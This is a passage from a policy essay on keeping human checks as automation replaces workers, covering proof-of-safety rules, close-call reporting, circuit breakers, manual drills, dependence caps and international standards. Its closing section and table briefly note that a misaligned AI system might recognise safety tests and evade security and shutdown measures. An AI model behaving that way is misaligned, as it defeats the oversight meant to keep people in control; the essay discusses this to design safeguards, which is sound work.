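Liability relies on the firm's own estimate of the danger, which a few years without accidents can easily distort. Requiring the firm to prove safety before it removes a person addresses both this slow learning and the difficulty of reversing a removal, because the person stays in the job while safety is still in dispute.

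For example, in 2021 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, began a project on whether large airliners could fly with fewer pilots in the cockpit. It found that, with current cockpits, flying with one pilot could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it continues. Airlines therefore keep the second pilot, although nobody has had to prove that flying with one is dangerous.

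IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot, citing fatigue, workload and the risk that the remaining pilot falls ill. Its members have jobs at stake, but it says EASA's assessment identified the same risks.

The example shows that the burden of proof can prevent a staffing cut, but not that the second pilot saves lives. A regulator could also set a standard of proof that nobody can meet. To show with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in a million flights, an airline would need about three million flights without an accident. Regulators therefore have to accept other evidence, such as simulator trials and records of what the second pilot does.

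California uses staged permits. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles of testing at each phase, ten times the distance for cars. The longer test is much more likely to reveal a high crash rate. A vehicle with twice the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison would have a 69% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, but only about a 2% chance of finishing 500,000 without one. The odds would differ for trucks because their crash rates differ from those of cars, and neither test would reveal much about a rare fault that affects a whole fleet.

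Companies must also submit a safety case that covers the vehicle's hardware, its software and the firm's readiness to operate it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes the permit, reporting and enforcement rules as stricter for every manufacturer. But a permit granted at launch won't stop a company from shrinking its remote assistance team three years later. To prevent that, the safety case would have to state how many assistants the company needs on its worst day, and the permit would have to lapse if the team fell below that number.

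A good safety case for removing a worker would start from what that person actually does, which may differ from the job description, as it probably did for the second employee in Uber's test cars. The firm could record the worker's interventions for several months, including during startups and storms, and then remove the position at a few sites first. The regulator should compare the risk after every later cut with the risk at the original staffing level, so that two cuts at the chemical plant that each quadrupled the risk would show up as a sixteenfold increase.

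Firms can game this process because they write the safety case and choose the evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A regulator can reduce this danger by paying independent engineers to look for flaws in the argument, but the regulator's own experts may still come to depend on the industry for information and future jobs.

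Proof of safety also takes time, and when the machine is safer than the person, more people die during the delay. It makes sense to require the most proof where an accident could kill many people or the firm could not easily bring the person back.

### Reports that show a check weakening

Regulators could learn faster if they counted close calls as well as accidents. If 100 close calls occurred for every major accident at plants like the invented one, 200 plants with the operator post filled would have about ten close calls a year, and 200 without it would have about 40. Regulators could see that difference within a year, whereas it would take ten years for the first group to have one major accident and the second to have four. The reports would have to include staffing and cover the kind of close call that leads to major accidents, because other safety measures can miss the danger, as at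 Texas City, where the low injury rate did not reflect the risk of an explosion.

Firms have an obvious reason not to report problems. Under the American rules on fuel tanks, an owner who fails to report a suspected leak can face a penalty of $11,000 a day, so by the twelfth day the penalty can exceed the average cleanup cost, which Yin, Kunreuther and White put at $125,000. The European presumption against companies that withhold evidence works similarly, but applies only once somebody has sued. Regulators should penalize concealment. If they also punish every honest report, staff will report less, or managers will redefine what counts as a close call.

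Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants may be an important backup for driverless cars, but objects that companies won't disclose how often the assistants help. Publishing only that number could do harm, because if investors and the public treat few requests as a sign of good technology, companies will have another reason to make their cars request help less often, even when they need it. It would be more useful to publish the longest waiting times, the number of assistants on duty in the busiest hour and how often their answers changed what a car did.

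Independent investigators uncovered most of what is known about the lost checks at Texas City, Lac-Mégantic and Tempe. But they usually can't compel anyone to act, as the Federal Railroad Administration's slow response to their recommendations shows. Their recommendations would be harder to ignore if recipients had to answer each one publicly by a deadline. Governments could still quietly weaken an investigator by cutting its budget.

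### Keeping another way to do the work

Prevention will sometimes fail, so firms and governments also need ways to stop a machine and manage without it. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers at three levels for accidental loss of control. A single site could have automatic switches and limits on how fast a system may act. National regulators could order shutdowns across an industry, and governments could agree in advance to jointly disconnect systems in several countries. If the breaker fails, the system should disconnect, and it should restart in a restricted mode while engineers look for the cause.

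Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have automatic cut-offs, so the idea is practical. But these examples don't show that a breaker would work on a country's driverless vehicles, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework needs much more work before anyone could use it. Disconnection is also a poor default for an aircraft in flight.

Gruetzemacher calls years of growing dependence and fading skills "slow capture". An ordinary breaker won't trip during slow capture, because nothing happens suddenly. A regulator could instead set limits on things that change slowly, such as a minimum number of people qualified to run a port by hand. Managers who keep hitting a limit will ask to relax it, so somebody outside the firm should control it and record the reason for every change.

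Manual drills would show whether people can still do the work. A port that handles 10,000 containers a day automatically and 4,000 by hand would handle 24,000 fewer containers a year if it worked by hand one day each quarter, or about 0.7% of its traffic. The evidence for such drills is indirect. Pilots practise rare failures in simulators, and the Finnish accountants recovered their skills through practice, but neither case shows how often a port would need a drill. A firm can improve its results by choosing a quiet day or bringing in retired staff, so the regulator should choose the date and require the usual shift to take part.

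Governments could also limit how far a city or industry depends on one automated system. Let *e* be the share of the service that people cannot do without, and *k* the extra load that the alternatives can take on. The automated share can then be at most

*s* = 1 − *e* / (1 + *k*).

If a city needs all its journeys and its other transport can carry 25% more than usual, driverless cars can safely provide up to 20% of journeys. If only 60% of journeys are essential, the limit rises to 52%.

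A strict cap would lead to more injuries where the machines are safer than human drivers. At Waymo's published rates, every million miles returned to human drivers would add about three injury crashes. Increasing *k* would usually be better, for example by keeping spare buses and drivers on call. Regulators would need to check that this reserve is real, because ten firms could name the same contractor as their backup and then all need it in the same week.

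Gruetzemacher argues that good fallbacks also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, because they know that food and medicine will keep arriving. Gruetzemacher suggests that large power plants keep a physical shutdown that people control and no cyberattack can bypass. Robots would need regular permission, enforced by their hardware, from infrastructure under human control. However, a failure in the permission system could stop every robot at once.

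### Rivals in other countries

Operators, drills and spare buses cost money that a foreign competitor may not have to spend. If the chemical plant sells $200 million of goods a year at a 2% profit, its $400,000 post equals a tenth of that profit. A government can require every plant in the country to fill such a post, but customers may then buy from abroad.

The Product Liability Directive solves part of this problem. If a robot's maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable too, so foreign makers get no advantage from weaker laws in their own countries. But the directive doesn't help with goods the robots produce. Steel isn't defective just because a foreign mill dismissed all its supervisors, and the importer isn't liable for accidents at the mill. To protect careful mills, governments would have to adopt a common standard for running the machinery or make imports conditional on meeting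 one.

Aviation already has a forum for such standards in the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets rules for international flights. IFALPA took its case on crew size to the organization's assembly. If one country let its airlines fly with a single pilot, their costs would fall, and airlines elsewhere would probably demand the same permission.

Common standards can also be too weak, since countries may agree only on what the least cautious country will accept. The directive generally forbids EU countries from adopting stricter or looser rules, but Mondaq found that national drafts still differed. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification for robots controlled by AI, with industry standards used until governments catch up, but companies that write their own standards have little reason to require expensive staff.

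### Which tools help against which kind of loss

Security measures and tests for misaligned behaviour do little to stop cost pressure from removing human control. A machine that works properly and has no hidden aims can satisfy all of them and still lose its last supervisor.

The threat of compensation claims is unlikely to deter a hostile government or a misaligned AI system. Liability can still make manufacturers protect their machines better, because the European directive counts poor cybersecurity as a possible defect, and a hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

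Fallback capacity helps with both kinds of loss, because people need another way to do the work no matter why the machine failed. An attacker might also target the backup, so the backup should share as little software and equipment as possible with the main system.

| Tool | Main failure it addresses | Against structural loss | Against intent-driven loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | External cost | Strong if the firm can pay and the premium reflects the human check | Weak, apart from encouraging better security |
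| Proof before removal | Slow learning and irreversibility | Strong against planned cuts, weaker against fading skill or attention | Some help, by keeping people who might notice an intruder |
| Incident and intervention reports | Slow learning | Useful if firms report honestly and regulators act | Some help, but an opponent may hide its actions |
| Circuit breakers | Faults that spread too fast for people to stop | Strong against runaway machines, weak against lost skills | Useful if the opponent cannot disable them |
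| Manual drills and limits on dependence | Irreversibility | Strong | Strong, because people can afford to switch the machines off |
| Common international standards | Competition | Strong if countries enforce them | Little, unless they include security |
| Security measures | Unauthorised access | Little | Strong against many human attackers, less certain against a very capable AI system |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Hidden or unintended aims | Little | Useful, but a system may recognise the test |
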